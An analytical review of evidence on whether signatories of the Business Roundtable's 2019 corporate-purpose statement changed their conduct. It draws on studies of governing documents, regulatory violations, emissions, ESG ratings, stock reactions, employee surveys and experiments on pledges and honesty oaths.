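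Joshua Bolten, then the Roundtable's president, had already given a similar answer to the survey about board approval. He told the *Financial Times*, in a remark Bebchuk and Tallarita quote, that most signatories thought they were already running their companies like this, "so why would they need to get board approval?" The Society for Corporate Governance, which represents corporate secretaries, said the chief executives had not meant to signal a significant shift. Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that both answers concede their point.

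They are right about what the pledge was meant to change. If the signatories were describing what they already did, nobody should have expected them to act very differently afterwards. In its second-anniversary release, the Business Roundtable (2021) repeated that the signatories also meant to challenge themselves to do more, but it did not say how that would be measured.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with how the Roundtable had advertised the statement. Its 2019 announcement described a move "away from shareholder primacy", which sounds like a change of policy. Two years later, its spokeswoman defended a view compatible with the Roundtable's 1997 text, which also supported treating employees and suppliers well for shareholders' sake.

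But the concession does not establish the PR hypothesis, which is a claim about motives as well as results. The unchanged documents are evidence that signatories planned to carry on as before, but they are little evidence of why the chief executives signed. A chief executive who sincerely believed that the company already treated people well would also have left the documents alone. So there are at least three explanations to compare.

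| Reading of the statement | Documents after signing | Conduct before signing | Conduct after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to change | Change | No clear prediction | Improves more than at similar firms |
| Publicity | Stay the same | No better than at similar firms | Changes no more than at similar firms |
| Description of existing practice | Stay the same | Better than at similar firms | Changes no more than at similar firms |

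The documents are evidence against the first reading but do not show which of the other two is right. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that signatories broke the law more often than their peers, which is some evidence against the third.

The documents also show little sign of decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy but does not follow it, because most signatories did not change the formal rules for their boards. Decoupling could still have occurred in sustainability reports or departmental policies, which the study did not cover.

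### Changes that governing documents would miss

In September 2020 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2020) wrote to the Roundtable, charging that the signatories had clearly not kept their commitments. The Business Roundtable (2020) replied that "our companies' actions speak for themselves" and gave several pages of examples of what signatories had done for workers, customers and communities, including Walmart's $1.1 billion in bonuses for frontline staff and Bank of America's $20 minimum wage.

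According to an internal survey of Roundtable members cited in the 2021 release, more than 80% of companies had expanded paid leave during the pandemic, and more than half had paid additional bonuses to frontline workers. These changes would not appear in the documents that Bebchuk and Tallarita collected, but they surely mattered more to those workers than a new sentence in the governance guidelines.

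Yet the survey cannot show that the statement caused any of it. It includes no comparison with companies outside the Roundtable, many of which also had to keep staff at work during a pandemic. Some of the measures also count actions that may predate the statement. Nearly 90% of companies had reviewed whether they paid staff equitably "in the last three years", a period that began a year before anyone signed.

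In its letter to Warren, the Roundtable restated its opposition to "radical changes to corporate governance structures" and to her Accountable Capitalism Act, a bill that would oblige directors of very large companies to consider all stakeholders. The signatories were claiming to do voluntarily much of what they did not want the law to require. In the same letter, however, the Roundtable supported some laws that would help stakeholders: a higher federal minimum wage, guaranteed paid family leave and, where feasible, a price on carbon.

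### Pressure to withdraw the statement

By 2024 the loudest complaints came from the right. The 14 treasurers, all Republicans, wrote to Bolten on 28 August to urge the Roundtable to return to maximizing shareholder value. According to FOX Business' *State treasurers to Business Roundtable* (2024), they also asked chief executives to withdraw their companies' signatures and wanted the Roundtable to issue a new document on corporate purpose.

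The treasurers cited the finding that 47 of 48 companies had signed without board approval, but unlike Bebchuk and Tallarita, they thought the statement had changed companies a great deal. They blamed it for racial hiring targets, banks' promises to reach net-zero emissions, and JPMorgan's 2020 pledge to spend an additional $750 million with Black, Hispanic and Latino suppliers, which the bank reported meeting two years early. These are real decisions that wouldn't show up in a study of bylaws. But the treasurers' main evidence that the statement caused them is that they came after August 2019. The 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd also came after that date, and they pushed many companies to make promises about race whether or not they had signed the statement.

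The Roundtable stood by its statement. *GOP State Treasurers Urge Business Group to Put Shareholders First* (2024) reports that its spokeswoman referred Bloomberg to an essay the association had published twelve days before the letter, for the statement's fifth anniversary. The essay repeated that stakeholders' interests are inseparable in the long term. It also said, in a passage quoted by FOX Business, that the statement "was not a call on companies to address every societal challenge". It argued that companies should concentrate on the people who contribute directly to their success, because this would make them more successful. That position is close to the enlightened shareholder value in General Motors' guidelines, and it does not require a company to help workers or a town when doing so would cost shareholders money they would never recover.

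The Business Roundtable still had the statement on its website in July 2026, and in September the site menu shown on its *Policy Perspectives* page still listed "Purpose of a Corporation". Bolten's successor is Kristen Silverberg, whose appointment the U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed in *U.S. Chamber Congratulates Josh Bolten and Kristen Silverberg, Business Roundtable* (2026). She takes over a statement that the Roundtable has kept through seven years of criticism from both parties, while describing it in terms that require less and less of the companies that signed.

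## How Business Roundtable signatories behaved compared with similar firms

Signatories could have behaved differently after August 2019 even though their governing documents stayed the same, so Raghunandan and Rajgopal examined government penalty records. They used Violation Tracker, a database of penalties above $5,000 from over 50 federal agencies, compiled by the non-profit Good Jobs First. Workplace safety violations are the most common entries, and others involve underpaid wages, illegal attempts to keep out unions, and pollution. The fines are tiny for companies of this size. The median fine from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, is below $10,000, so whether a company has a violation on record is more informative than how much it paid.

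### Building a comparison group

Of the 181 original signatories, 153 were listed US companies, and 141 of those had complete data for both 2018 and 2020. More than half belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Most of the 3,961 listed firms available for comparison were much smaller, so their simple average would be a poor guide to how the signatories would have behaved without signing.

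Raghunandan and Rajgopal used entropy balancing, which weights the comparison firms so that, as a group, they resemble the signatories. Suppose the average signatory is worth $50 billion, and the comparison group has 90 firms worth $10 billion each and 10 worth $110 billion each, for an average of $20 billion. Raising the large firms' combined weight from 10% to 40% raises the average to 0.4 × 110 + 0.6 × 10 = $50 billion. Each large firm then counts six times as much as each small one.

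The two researchers used weights to match both the average and the spread of twelve characteristics at once, including market value, profitability, debt, growth and foreign sales. Many sets of weights might achieve this, and entropy balancing selects the one closest to equal weights. Uneven weights make the results less precise. The 100 firms in the example provide only about as much information as 50 equally weighted firms, and the 3,961 real firms also provide less information than they would if weighted equally.

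### Violations before and after signing

In 2018 the signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than their weighted peers to have a violation of any kind, 14.3 points more likely to have a labour violation and 10.8 points more likely to have an environmental one. Across the weighted sample, 54% of yearly company records contain at least one violation. As a check, Raghunandan and Rajgopal repeated the comparison for 2017–18 and 2020–21, counting a company if it had a violation in either year of a pair.

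| Type of violation and years compared | Gap before signing (points) | Change in the gap | 95% range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, 2018 and 2020 | 21.2 | −3.4 | −16 to +9 |
| Labour, 2018 and 2020 | 14.3 | −2.7 | −17 to +11 |
| Environmental, 2018 and 2020 | 10.8 | +1.9 | −6 to +10 |
| Any, 2017–18 and 2020–21 | 22.3 | −1.7 | −14 to +10 |
| Labour, 2017–18 and 2020–21 | 22.9 | −3.3 | −16 to +9 |
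| Environmental, 2017–18 and 2020–21 | 16.0 | −0.8 | −10 to +9 |

A negative change means that signatories improved relative to their peers. None of the six changes is statistically significant, and most are small compared with the gap between signatories and their peers. Each range is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. The standard error is the estimate divided by the t-statistic that Raghunandan and Rajgopal publish beside it.

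Signatories' worse record was limited to some kinds of misconduct. They were no more likely than their peers to pay a major settlement over wages or discrimination, settle a securities class action or be sanctioned by the SEC. Signatories that had changed their chief executive in the five years before the statement had much the same records as those that had not, so there is no support for the theory that new chief executives signed to make up for their predecessors' failings.

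### How large an improvement the study could have missed

For violations of any kind, the standard error of the change between 2018 and 2020 is about 6.4 points. To be statistically significant, an estimate would have needed to reach about 12.5 points, more than half of the original gap.

If signing had kept 6 in every 100 signatories from having a violation in a given year, that would have been a respectable result for a 300-word statement. But Raghunandan and Rajgopal would have had only about a 15% chance of finding a significant change. Even if signing had closed the whole labour gap, their chance of detecting it in the 2018 and 2020 data would have been about 50%. With the two-year data, that chance would have been above 90%, mainly because the gap is larger in those data.

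Their results are evidence against a transformation. In five of the six rows, the range excludes a change large enough to bring signatories level with their peers. A modest improvement or decline remains possible.

### Inspections, delays and the pandemic

The gap before signing may partly reflect the number of workplaces inspectors could visit. Suppose every workplace has a 1% chance of a recorded violation in a year. A company with 50 workplaces then has a 39% chance of at least one, and a company with 100 has a 63% chance. That 24-point difference is larger than the gap Raghunandan and Rajgopal found, even though the two companies' workplaces are equally safe.

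Entropy balancing does not remove this problem, because the number of workplaces is not among the twelve characteristics. A software company and a supermarket chain can have the same market value but very different numbers of workplaces. The two researchers report that their results hold when they measure size by employees or total assets, which helps, but companies with equally large workforces can still have different numbers of sites. The concern is realistic for this list, because Dammann and Lawrence found that, among companies with similar assets, those with more employees were more likely to sign.

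Having more workplaces is a much weaker explanation for the signatories' lack of improvement. A company with twice as many sites as its peers in 2018 probably still had about twice as many in 2020, so comparing changes over time removes most of the effect of having more sites.

But delays between an offence and its penalty could hide an improvement. Violation Tracker dates each case by the year of the penalty, so some 2020 cases may concern conduct from before August 2019. Raghunandan and Rajgopal expect little delay in labour and environmental cases, because agencies usually detect these violations while they are still going on. Adding data from 2021 should reduce the problem further, and the results still showed no improvement.

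The pandemic's effect is harder to separate out, because it hit industries differently and signing rates also varied by industry. Signing was most common in industries with many physical sites. Dammann and Lawrence's count for 2021 shows that 11.7% of listed utilities had signed, against 2% of financial and insurance companies. Power companies had to keep their plants running in 2020, while many insurers could send their staff home. One of Raghunandan and Rajgopal's tests helps by comparing each signatory's change with changes in the same industry, which removes any shock that hit the whole industry equally. The improvement in that test was 4.4 points, again not significant.

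The industry categories in that test are broad. Utilities, for example, include both coal-burning power producers and water companies. The researchers say that finer categories lead to the same conclusions. A more serious limitation is that they compared only one period before signing with one period after, so they could not check whether signatories and their peers had followed parallel trends before 2019, as the difference-in-differences method assumes.

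### Emissions, lobbying and subsidies

Carbon emissions offer a partly independent test because they do not depend on inspectors. In 2018, signatories' own operations and purchased energy produced about 50% more emissions than those of their weighted peers. Signatories also emitted more per dollar of revenue, by an amount equal to about half the sample average. Emissions from their suppliers and customers, which are much harder to estimate, did not differ significantly from those of their peers' suppliers and customers.

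After signing, signatories' total emissions fell by 12% to 18% relative to their peers, depending on the years and method. The fall is significant at the 5% level in three of the four versions. This is the most favourable result in the study, and it fits poorly with the researchers' summary that signatories did not improve. They discount it because emissions per dollar of revenue did not fall significantly, which suggests that signatories produced less rather than became cleaner. That is a reasonable reading for a pandemic year, but the estimate for emissions per dollar is also imprecise, and is compatible with an improvement of up to 18% of the sample average.

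Signatories also spent more on lobbying, both before and after the statement. Raghunandan and Rajgopal put the difference at 4.4 times, but they read a coefficient measured in logarithms as a multiple. The coefficient also combines whether a company lobbies at all with how much it spends if it does. Among companies that lobbied, the researchers found a much smaller difference.

In 2018, signatories were 20 percentage points more likely than similar firms to have received a government subsidy awarded to them individually, such as a tax break for a new plant. The researchers count this against signatories because they think a responsible company pays for its own facilities. But towns could equally be offering subsidies to the employers they most want to attract. The data are patchy after 2018, so it is unclear whether signatories relied less on subsidies after signing.

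In corporate governance, signatories resembled their peers on chief executives' pay, board independence and the strength of their defences against shareholders. However, their managers were 13 percentage points more likely to disagree about shareholder proposals with Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

### Companies that signed later

The theory of social pressure predicts that early signatories will differ more from their peers than companies that joined once signing was safe. Raghunandan and Rajgopal examined 40 listed companies that signed after August 2019. These late signatories were 11.8 percentage points more likely than their peers to have a violation, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the same test, the original signatories were 21.1 points more likely than their peers to have one.

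The researchers suggest that the original signatories were willing to risk going first because they had more to gain from a better image. If so, signing early signalled a poor record, whereas a costly signal should indicate a good one. But with only 40 companies, the estimate for late signatories could be off by 16 points in either direction, so the two groups may not differ. For labour violations, the two estimates are close, at 12.7 and 15.4 points.

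### Why ratings favour the signatories

Dammann and Lawrence judge the signatories much more favourably. They used ESG scores from the financial data company Refinitiv. After adjusting for size, debt and profitability, they found that signatories in 2019 scored 12.5 points higher out of 100 on both their treatment of workers and human rights, 6.7 higher on communities and 17.2 higher on emissions. Only product responsibility, their stand-in for the treatment of customers, showed no significant difference.

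Signatories scored better than similar firms on emissions and treatment of workers, yet they had higher emissions and more labour violations. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found higher Refinitiv scores in their own sample, which they attribute to fuller disclosure. Dammann and Lawrence reply that they controlled for size, so the higher scores do not simply reflect large companies having staff to write reports. But companies of the same size can still differ in how much they choose to publish.

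The two results may both be accurate, if decoupling had already separated signatories' policies and reports from their daily practice before anyone signed.

Dammann and Lawrence's second defence is that investors can decide for themselves whether ratings matter. A list that predicts ratings is useful to a fund that must hold highly rated companies, but less useful to someone who wants to know whether a warehouse is safe.

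Dammann and Lawrence's evidence that signatories improved after signing should be read more cautiously. Among companies with the same score in 2019, signatories' scores for communities and treatment of workers rose faster by 2021, although Dammann and Lawrence caution that the result for workers is not very robust. They found no significant improvement in environmental or human rights scores.

Yet the average gap did not widen. By the study's own figures, signatories' lead on treatment of workers fell from 12.5 points in 2019 to 11.0 in 2021, and their lead on communities fell from 6.7 to 5.6. Signatories can still appear to improve more than other companies because the test for improvement compares companies that started with the same score. For example, signatories' scores might fluctuate around 60 and other companies' around 50, with neither group changing overall. A signatory having a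 bad year and another company having a good one could then both score 55 in 2019. By 2021, each would have returned to its usual level, and the signatory would appear to have improved even though the difference between them existed before the pledge.

This may not explain the whole result, but it makes the faster rise weak evidence that the pledge had an effect. Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared the average gap directly and found that signatories' lead in the overall Refinitiv score shrank by more than half after the statement. They suggest that lower-rated companies had more room to improve, for example by publishing fuller sustainability reports, or that Refinitiv had begun to examine high scorers more closely.

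### Leaving Russia

In a test that does not rely on ratings, Dammann and Lawrence examined which companies ended their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They treated leaving as a sign of respect for human dignity, which the statement mentions. Signatories were 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to leave.

Leaving Russia was a concrete and often expensive decision, and it came more than two years after the signing. But the test covers more than 4,000 US companies and doesn't control for whether they had any business in Russia. A company with none, such as a regional bank in Ohio, could not have left. Signatories are often multinationals, so even after adjusting for size and industry, the difference between them and other companies may still reflect which ones had business in Russia. A comparison limited to companies operating there in early 2022 would be much more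 informative.

### Signatories in the first months of the pandemic

The pandemic was an early test of signatories' commitment to the pledge. *COVID-19 and Inequality* (Ward, Bufalari and colleagues, 2020) examined how they behaved between 21 February and 17 July 2020. The Ford Foundation funded the report, which the consultancy KKS Advisors produced with the Test of Corporate Purpose, an initiative founded that spring to check companies' conduct against their pledges.

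The researchers scored companies with data from Truvalue Labs, which uses machine learning to judge whether news coverage of a company is favourable. They compared signatories with other companies in the S&P 500, adjusting for size, profitability, debt and industry. On a scale from 0 to 100, US signatories scored 0.82 points lower than other companies on their response to the pandemic and 2.38 points higher on inequality. Both differences are statistically significant but too small to matter much. By comparison, companies with a good record on inequality before 2020 scored 21 points higher on inequality than the rest.

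The foreword nonetheless says the study unmasked "purpose-washing". Thorbecke's ABC News article, *Stakeholder capitalism commitments mostly for show amid COVID-19, report finds* (2020), reported that most signatories had not followed through. The scores cannot support that claim, because they show that signatories were about as well regarded as other large companies, not how many kept their word. The pandemic score is also an odd measure of how companies treated people in the crisis, since data security and customer privacy make up 42% of it.

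JUST Capital objected within days in *Have Business Roundtable Companies Really Underperformed on Stakeholder Promises This Year?*, reporting that Roundtable companies had done better than others in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, on several measures of pandemic response and racial equity. Its analysts had tracked more than 80 kinds of action, including paid sick leave, bonuses and protective equipment. These are closer to what workers experienced than the tone of news coverage is. But the analysts relied partly on company disclosures and did not compare signatories' improvement with that of other firms.

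Tyler Wry, a management professor at the Wharton School, studied job losses and payments to shareholders. He told Marketplace (*How are CEOs doing on their stakeholders pledge?*) that signatories had done no better than other S&P 500 companies once the pandemic hit, and had done less than some of their peers on layoffs and furloughs. The worst responses came from signatories that had paid out the most to shareholders before signing. Like Raghunandan and Rajgopal, he found that signatories had behaved worse than similar companies to begin with.

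But Wry also found that, in the months between the signing and the pandemic, signatories cut dividends and share buybacks (purchases of their own shares) and took other steps toward the statement's goals. He guessed that without the pandemic they would have had "some reasonable success". Glambosky, Jory and Ngo, in *Stock market response to the statement on the purpose of a corporation*, likewise found that signatories' buybacks fell relative to those of comparable companies in the quarters after the statement.

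Two separate analyses thus point to a real change in how signatories used their money, but they don't show whether stakeholders gained from it. A company that spends $1 billion less on buybacks can raise wages, but it can also repay debt or keep the cash. Companies that had recently bought back unusually large amounts might also have reduced buybacks without the pledge. The case for attributing the change to the pledge would be stronger with evidence that the money reached workers, suppliers or communities, which neither analysis provides.

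Marlo and Perry (2023), in *An assessment of the business roundtable's corporation purpose redefinition*, compared companies that belonged to the Roundtable with companies that did not in the years after the statement. They found very limited evidence that other stakeholders were better off, while executives' pay rose significantly. The rise in pay seems to conflict with Raghunandan and Rajgopal, who found no significant change in chief executives' pay relative to companies of similar size in the same industry. Marlo and Perry also found that members' shares had outperformed, which is one possible reason. Executives receive much of their pay in shares, so their pay would rise with the share price whether or not the statement contributed.

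### What share prices reveal

Several researchers examined how investors reacted on 19 August 2019. They estimated how much each share price should have moved given the wider market, and treated any difference from the actual move as an abnormal return.

| Researchers | Abnormal return of signatories or members |
|---|---|
| Dammann and Lawrence | 0.5% to 0.7% over two days |
| Glambosky and colleagues | 0.24% to 0.40% around the announcement |
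| Marlo and Perry | Positive, starting a week before the announcement |
| Raghunandan and Rajgopal | Not significant over two or five days; 2.4% over 19 days |

The main difficulty is that every company in the original group signed on the same day. Large companies' shares tend to rise and fall together, so 141 or 163 signatories do not provide that many separate pieces of evidence. If investors favoured large companies that Monday for a reason unrelated to the pledge, nearly all the signatories' shares would have risen.

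To check their result, Dammann and Lawrence ran the same test on every other trading day in 2019. They found a statistically significant movement of at least 0.5% on 9% of those days, far more often than expected by chance. When they compared a single portfolio of signatories with a portfolio of other companies, the reaction was no longer significant. They concluded that their result was not convincing evidence against the view that the statement was cheap talk.

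Even a reliable increase in share prices would be hard to interpret. Glambosky and colleagues see it as vindicating the idea that serving stakeholders creates value for shareholders. But investors might also welcome a statement that improves a company's image and costs it nothing. If they had expected signatories to sacrifice profits for workers or towns, share prices should have fallen.

### Selection effects and pledge effects together

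Before they signed, signatories published more and earned better ratings than other companies, but they also had more violations on record and higher emissions per dollar of revenue. The number of workplaces may explain part of the difference in violations, but it does not explain the difference in emissions. An investor looking for considerate companies would probably not have found them by using the list, despite the signatories' better ratings.

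This makes it hard to accept the Roundtable's claim that the statement described what signatories were already doing. The evidence on conduct fits the publicity explanation better, although some companies with poor records might also have signed because they sincerely wanted to do better.

There is no convincing evidence that signing changed how companies treated their stakeholders. Lower buybacks, lower total emissions and better community scores are the most promising signs, but each has a plausible explanation other than the pledge. The penalty records are good evidence against a large effect up to 2021, but not against a small one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point fall in violations, Raghunandan and Rajgopal would have needed a standard error about a third as large, which takes roughly nine times as much data, and their sample already included almost every listed company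 that signed in August 2019.

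## Surveys and experiments on stated values and behaviour

Employee surveys can cover more companies than signed the Roundtable's statement, and experiments can remove the selection effects that complicate comparisons between signatories and other firms.

### What companies proclaim and what employees perceive

*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) measures separately what companies proclaim and what their employees perceive. It starts from a dispute over Goldman Sachs, whose IPO prospectus opened with a list of business principles that included "Integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business". Greg Smith, a vice president who later resigned, wrote in the *New York Times* that he saw "virtually no trace" of the culture he had loved. Goldman disputed this, and its employees' survey answers still placed it among the 100 best US companies to work for.

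Researchers read the websites of all S&P 500 companies between June and October 2011 and found that about 85% advertised values of some kind, and 70% advertised integrity or a related word such as honesty. These claims had no detectable relation to profit margins, the frequency of class action suits or Tobin's q, which compares the market value of a company's assets with their value in its accounts. The researchers suspect that many of the claims are empty.

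The exception was customer satisfaction, which was higher at companies that advertised integrity. This matters because customers are stakeholders, and a pledge could help them without raising profits. But the study does not follow companies over time, so those that already pleased their customers may have been more willing to advertise integrity.

Scandals prove little about whether stated values affect conduct, though sceptics often cite them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* mentions Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Barclays, which all had ethics or integrity among their stated values. But if 70% of large companies advertise integrity, and doing so has no connection with conduct, about 70% of scandals at large companies will still involve companies that advertise it.

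Guiso and colleagues measured employees' perceptions using surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. The surveys covered about 410,000 full-time employees of 679 companies between 2007 and 2011. Employees rated statements such as "Management's actions match its words" from 1 (almost always untrue) to 5 (almost always true). Among listed companies, an integrity rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a Tobin's q 0.19 standard deviations higher.

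Contented employees tend to give high marks for everything, including their managers' honesty, and they may be contented because the company is doing well. To remove this "halo effect", the researchers controlled for employees' answers about whether their workplace is physically safe, which has little to do with integrity. When they instead controlled for answers to "I can be myself around here", the estimate for Tobin's q rose from 0.19 to 0.47, and the relation between integrity and job applications changed from negative to positive. Perceived integrity seems to go with a higher market value, but the strength of the relation is very uncertain.

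In *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance*, Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim measured purpose using 456,666 responses to the same institute's surveys from 429 listed companies. They found no clear relation between employees' overall sense of purpose and financial results. Companies did better only where employees had a sense of purpose and also believed that management knew where it was going and made its expectations clear. Purpose combined with camaraderie, as in a workplace that feels like a family, did not predict better performance.

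Gartenberg and her colleagues found that moving from the bottom tenth of companies to the top tenth on purpose with clarity was associated with a 3.8% increase in return on assets. This link disappeared once they held the previous year's return constant, so financial success may have come first. A smaller link with Tobin's q survived the same test. The link between purpose and performance came entirely from the answers of middle managers and salaried professionals. The researchers take this as evidence that success was not simply making people feel purposeful, because good results should most please executives and sales staff, whose pay depends on those results.

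In ProMarket (2021), the same team reported that the sense of purpose weakens at each step down the hierarchy. This may help explain why chief executives told the Roundtable that they already served all their stakeholders. They could sincerely believe it while the hourly workers named in the pledge saw much less evidence of it.

The two studies are consistent because websites show only what companies were willing to write, while surveys record what employees concluded from watching their managers. *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), a preliminary version of the paper by Guiso and his co-authors, found no correlation between advertised values and the values that employees, and even managers, shared. The main text of the 2013 version does not repeat that comparison, so this finding deserves less weight than their other results.

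Neither study shows that publishing a pledge gives employees a sense of purpose. Gartenberg and her colleagues did not record what the companies had published, and Guiso and his co-authors did not compare employees' answers before and after a company began to advertise its values. A pledge could even lower a company's score on "Management's actions match its words", because it gives employees more promises to compare with what managers do. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite a survey by Graham, Grennan, Harvey and Rajgopal (2022), in which executives reported better productivity, innovation and ethical behaviour where daily norms matched a company's stated values. This suggests that living up to the values matters more than announcing them, but the executives were judging their own companies.

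Ownership may affect whether managers keep their word. Guiso and colleagues found that employees of listed companies rated their managers' integrity 0.21 standard deviations lower than employees of similar private companies did. That fits the argument that pressure from shareholders makes promises harder to keep, but companies that chose to list may already have differed from those that stayed private. The data include only two companies surveyed both before and after listing, and the integrity score fell sharply at one and rose slightly at the other.

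### Diversity statements and discrimination in hiring

In an audit study, researchers send employers invented applications that differ in one respect and count the replies. Kang, DeCelles, Tilcsik and Jun (2016) used this method to test whether employers that advertise a commitment to diversity discriminate less. They sent some résumés with signs that the applicant belonged to a racial minority, and others that they had "whitened" by removing or disguising those signs.

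The whitened résumés were more than twice as likely to get a callback, according to the University of Toronto, where Kang teaches. They had this advantage whether or not the job advertisement mentioned diversity.

The researchers also found that minority job seekers were half as likely to whiten their résumés when applying to an employer that promoted diversity. A diversity statement could therefore leave them worse off. Suppose, with invented figures, that all employers, with or without a diversity statement, call back 10% of unwhitened résumés and 20% of whitened ones. If 40% of minority applicants whiten their résumés for an employer without a statement, 14% of them get a callback. If only 20% whiten their résumés for an employer with one, 12% get a callback.

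The experiment randomly assigned résumés to employers, but the employers wrote their own advertisements, so it does not isolate the effect of adopting a diversity statement. Employers that adopted one might have discriminated more than others beforehand and then improved to the same level. Whether or not that happened, the statement did not help applicants identify fairer employers.

The study is more relevant to corporate conduct than most experiments because it examined real hiring decisions. The result is also a plausible case of decoupling, since the person who writes a company's job advertisements may never meet the people who sort the applications.

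### What a company can gain from a social message

Henderson and Van den Steen's theory, in which purpose becomes part of employees' identity, implies that people will accept less pay from a company with a social purpose. Burbano tested this in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), using two online marketplaces where employers hire people for short jobs. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

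A researcher posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked 434 US workers which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept for a one-minute task. She then drew a payment at random, and only workers who had agreed to that amount could do the task. This gave workers a reason to answer honestly, because asking for more than their true minimum risked losing a job they wanted. The 342 workers who had first read about the company's charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, 11% less than the 15.8 cents requested by the 92 who had not. The difference was only marginally significant.

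The message had a larger effect on the best workers. Without it, those with perfect approval ratings asked for about 7 cents more than the others. After reading it, they gave up about 6 of those cents.

For the second experiment, Burbano worked with a start-up that advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance. A randomly chosen half of the applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment and hoped they would support its efforts to be socially responsible. The message did not describe any donation or policy. Applicants who saw it bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average among those who did not. There were only 79 applicants, so a few very high bids strongly affected the 44% figure.

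| How Burbano compared the bids | Reduction after the message |
|---|---|
| Average of all bids | $57 |
| Median bid | $33 |
| Average, adjusted for applicants' characteristics | $49 |
| Adjusted average without the highest and lowest 2% of bids | $33 |
| Adjusted average without bids more than three standard deviations from the mean | $28 |

The smaller figures are probably more reliable. By chance, the group that read the message included more people living in Asia and fewer in the United States, though an effect remained after adjusting for this. The message also mentioned excellent customer service, and Burbano acknowledges that she cannot separate the influence of that phrase from the rest.

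Workers seem to have taken the messages as evidence of how the employer would treat them. In the first experiment, 46% of those who read about the charitable giving agreed that it was a sign of a trustworthy employer, and those who agreed asked for less money. But workers could not check the claim, so an employer with no intention of helping anyone could have sent the Elance applicants the same message and received the same low bids.

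A social message can also bring in more applicants. Hedblom, Hickman and List, in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, created a firm and studied more than 1,100 job seekers. Advertising the firm as socially responsible raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% increase in wages would have. Together with Burbano's results, this finding gives companies a good commercial reason to make a pledge, whether or not they intend to keep it.

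### Moral licensing

People who have done something good sometimes feel freer to behave badly afterwards, which psychologists call moral licensing. Someone who has donated to an environmental charity, for example, may feel less guilty about taking the car on a short trip. Employees can also feel this way about their company's good deeds. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business warns that taking part in a company's social programmes can lead staff to behave unethically in other parts of their work.

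*When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports a field experiment by John List and Fatemeh Momeni with more than 1,500 workers. When the firm introduced corporate social responsibility, the share of workers who shirked their main duties rose by 24%, equivalent to a rise from, for example, 20 in every 100 workers to about 25. The pattern across different versions of the experiment fitted moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly.

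The workers may also have shirked because they felt less guilty about giving poor work to a firm they believed had money to spare. In Burbano's first experiment, about a quarter of the workers who read about charitable giving thought it showed that the employer had excess profits. If the cause is licensing, a company might avoid giving its staff credit for its donations. If workers think the company is too rich to be harmed, it might do better to explain who suffers when they shirk.

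In Burbano's *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, news of charitable donations made online workers feel closer to their employer, especially if they had felt distant from it before. A company's giving could therefore make some workers more loyal while others use its good deeds as an excuse.

Licensing could also affect the executives who make a pledge. A chief executive who has signed might feel that the company has done its part and pay less attention to factory safety, and the pledge would then make conduct worse. List and Momeni studied workers, so their experiment is only indirect evidence for this effect. The violation records that Raghunandan and Rajgopal examined show no clear sign of it but don't rule it out.

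### Which promises reduce cheating

Experiments on honesty oaths provide the best evidence that a promise can change behaviour. Zickfeld and colleagues asked 44 researchers to propose and select oaths, then tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants played an online game in which they could keep more money by under-reporting their income for tax. In *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good*, the preprint of a study published in a journal in 2025, they report that ten of the oaths significantly improved tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

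The wording of the oath made a large difference. Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* reports that 31.3% of participants were dishonest without an oath, compared with 18.5% with the most effective oath, a more specific version of the basic one. The next most effective oaths defined dishonesty or stated the rules, such as "I understand that misreporting is forbidden in this study". Oaths that appealed to social bonds or self-image had no significant effect.

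Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best, although the experts came closer. A board drafting a pledge should therefore not assume that the most stirring version will have the most influence.

*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found across seven studies that people cheated less after promising that the information they gave was true. Committing themselves to another person had no such effect. Participants had to type out the promise because the researchers expected the effort to strengthen their commitment.

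*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* tested an oath on future managers, who played games in which they could send another player a false message. Signing an oath to tell the truth reduced the share of false messages from 56% to 41%, though the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The oath more than halved lies that benefited the sender at the other player's expense, but it had much less effect on lies that benefited both players. Executives may find it easier to excuse breaking a pledge because they can usually name someone else who gains, such as shareholders or the employees who keep their jobs.

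### From online tasks to boardrooms

The finding about specific wording is the most likely to apply to companies. Vague pledges are hard for outsiders to enforce, and the oath experiments suggest that they also influence the people who make them less than specific pledges do. A director who has promised to "deliver value" to every stakeholder can approve almost any decision without feeling dishonest, because that promise, unlike a promise not to misreport income, doesn't make clear what would break it.

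In six of the seven studies in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, participants made their promise right before the task. A company, however, may face its first expensive test years after signing a pledge, when a different chief executive may be in charge. These experiments do not show whether a promise still influences people after so long, or whether it influences a successor who never made it.

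The stakes are also much higher in a boardroom than in an online game, though an executive has less at stake personally than the company does. If breaking a pledge saves a company $100 million, an executive who owns 0.1% of the shares gains about $100,000. To prevent the breach, the executive's reluctance to break a promise only has to outweigh that personal gain. But $100,000 is still far more than anyone could earn by cheating in an online game, and a bonus or the fear of dismissal may add to the incentive to break the pledge.

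People in the tax game also decided alone. Directors decide as a group, so each can feel less responsible for the result, and they can tell themselves they owe it to shareholders to save the money. But colleagues who remember the pledge can object, which nobody could do in the game.

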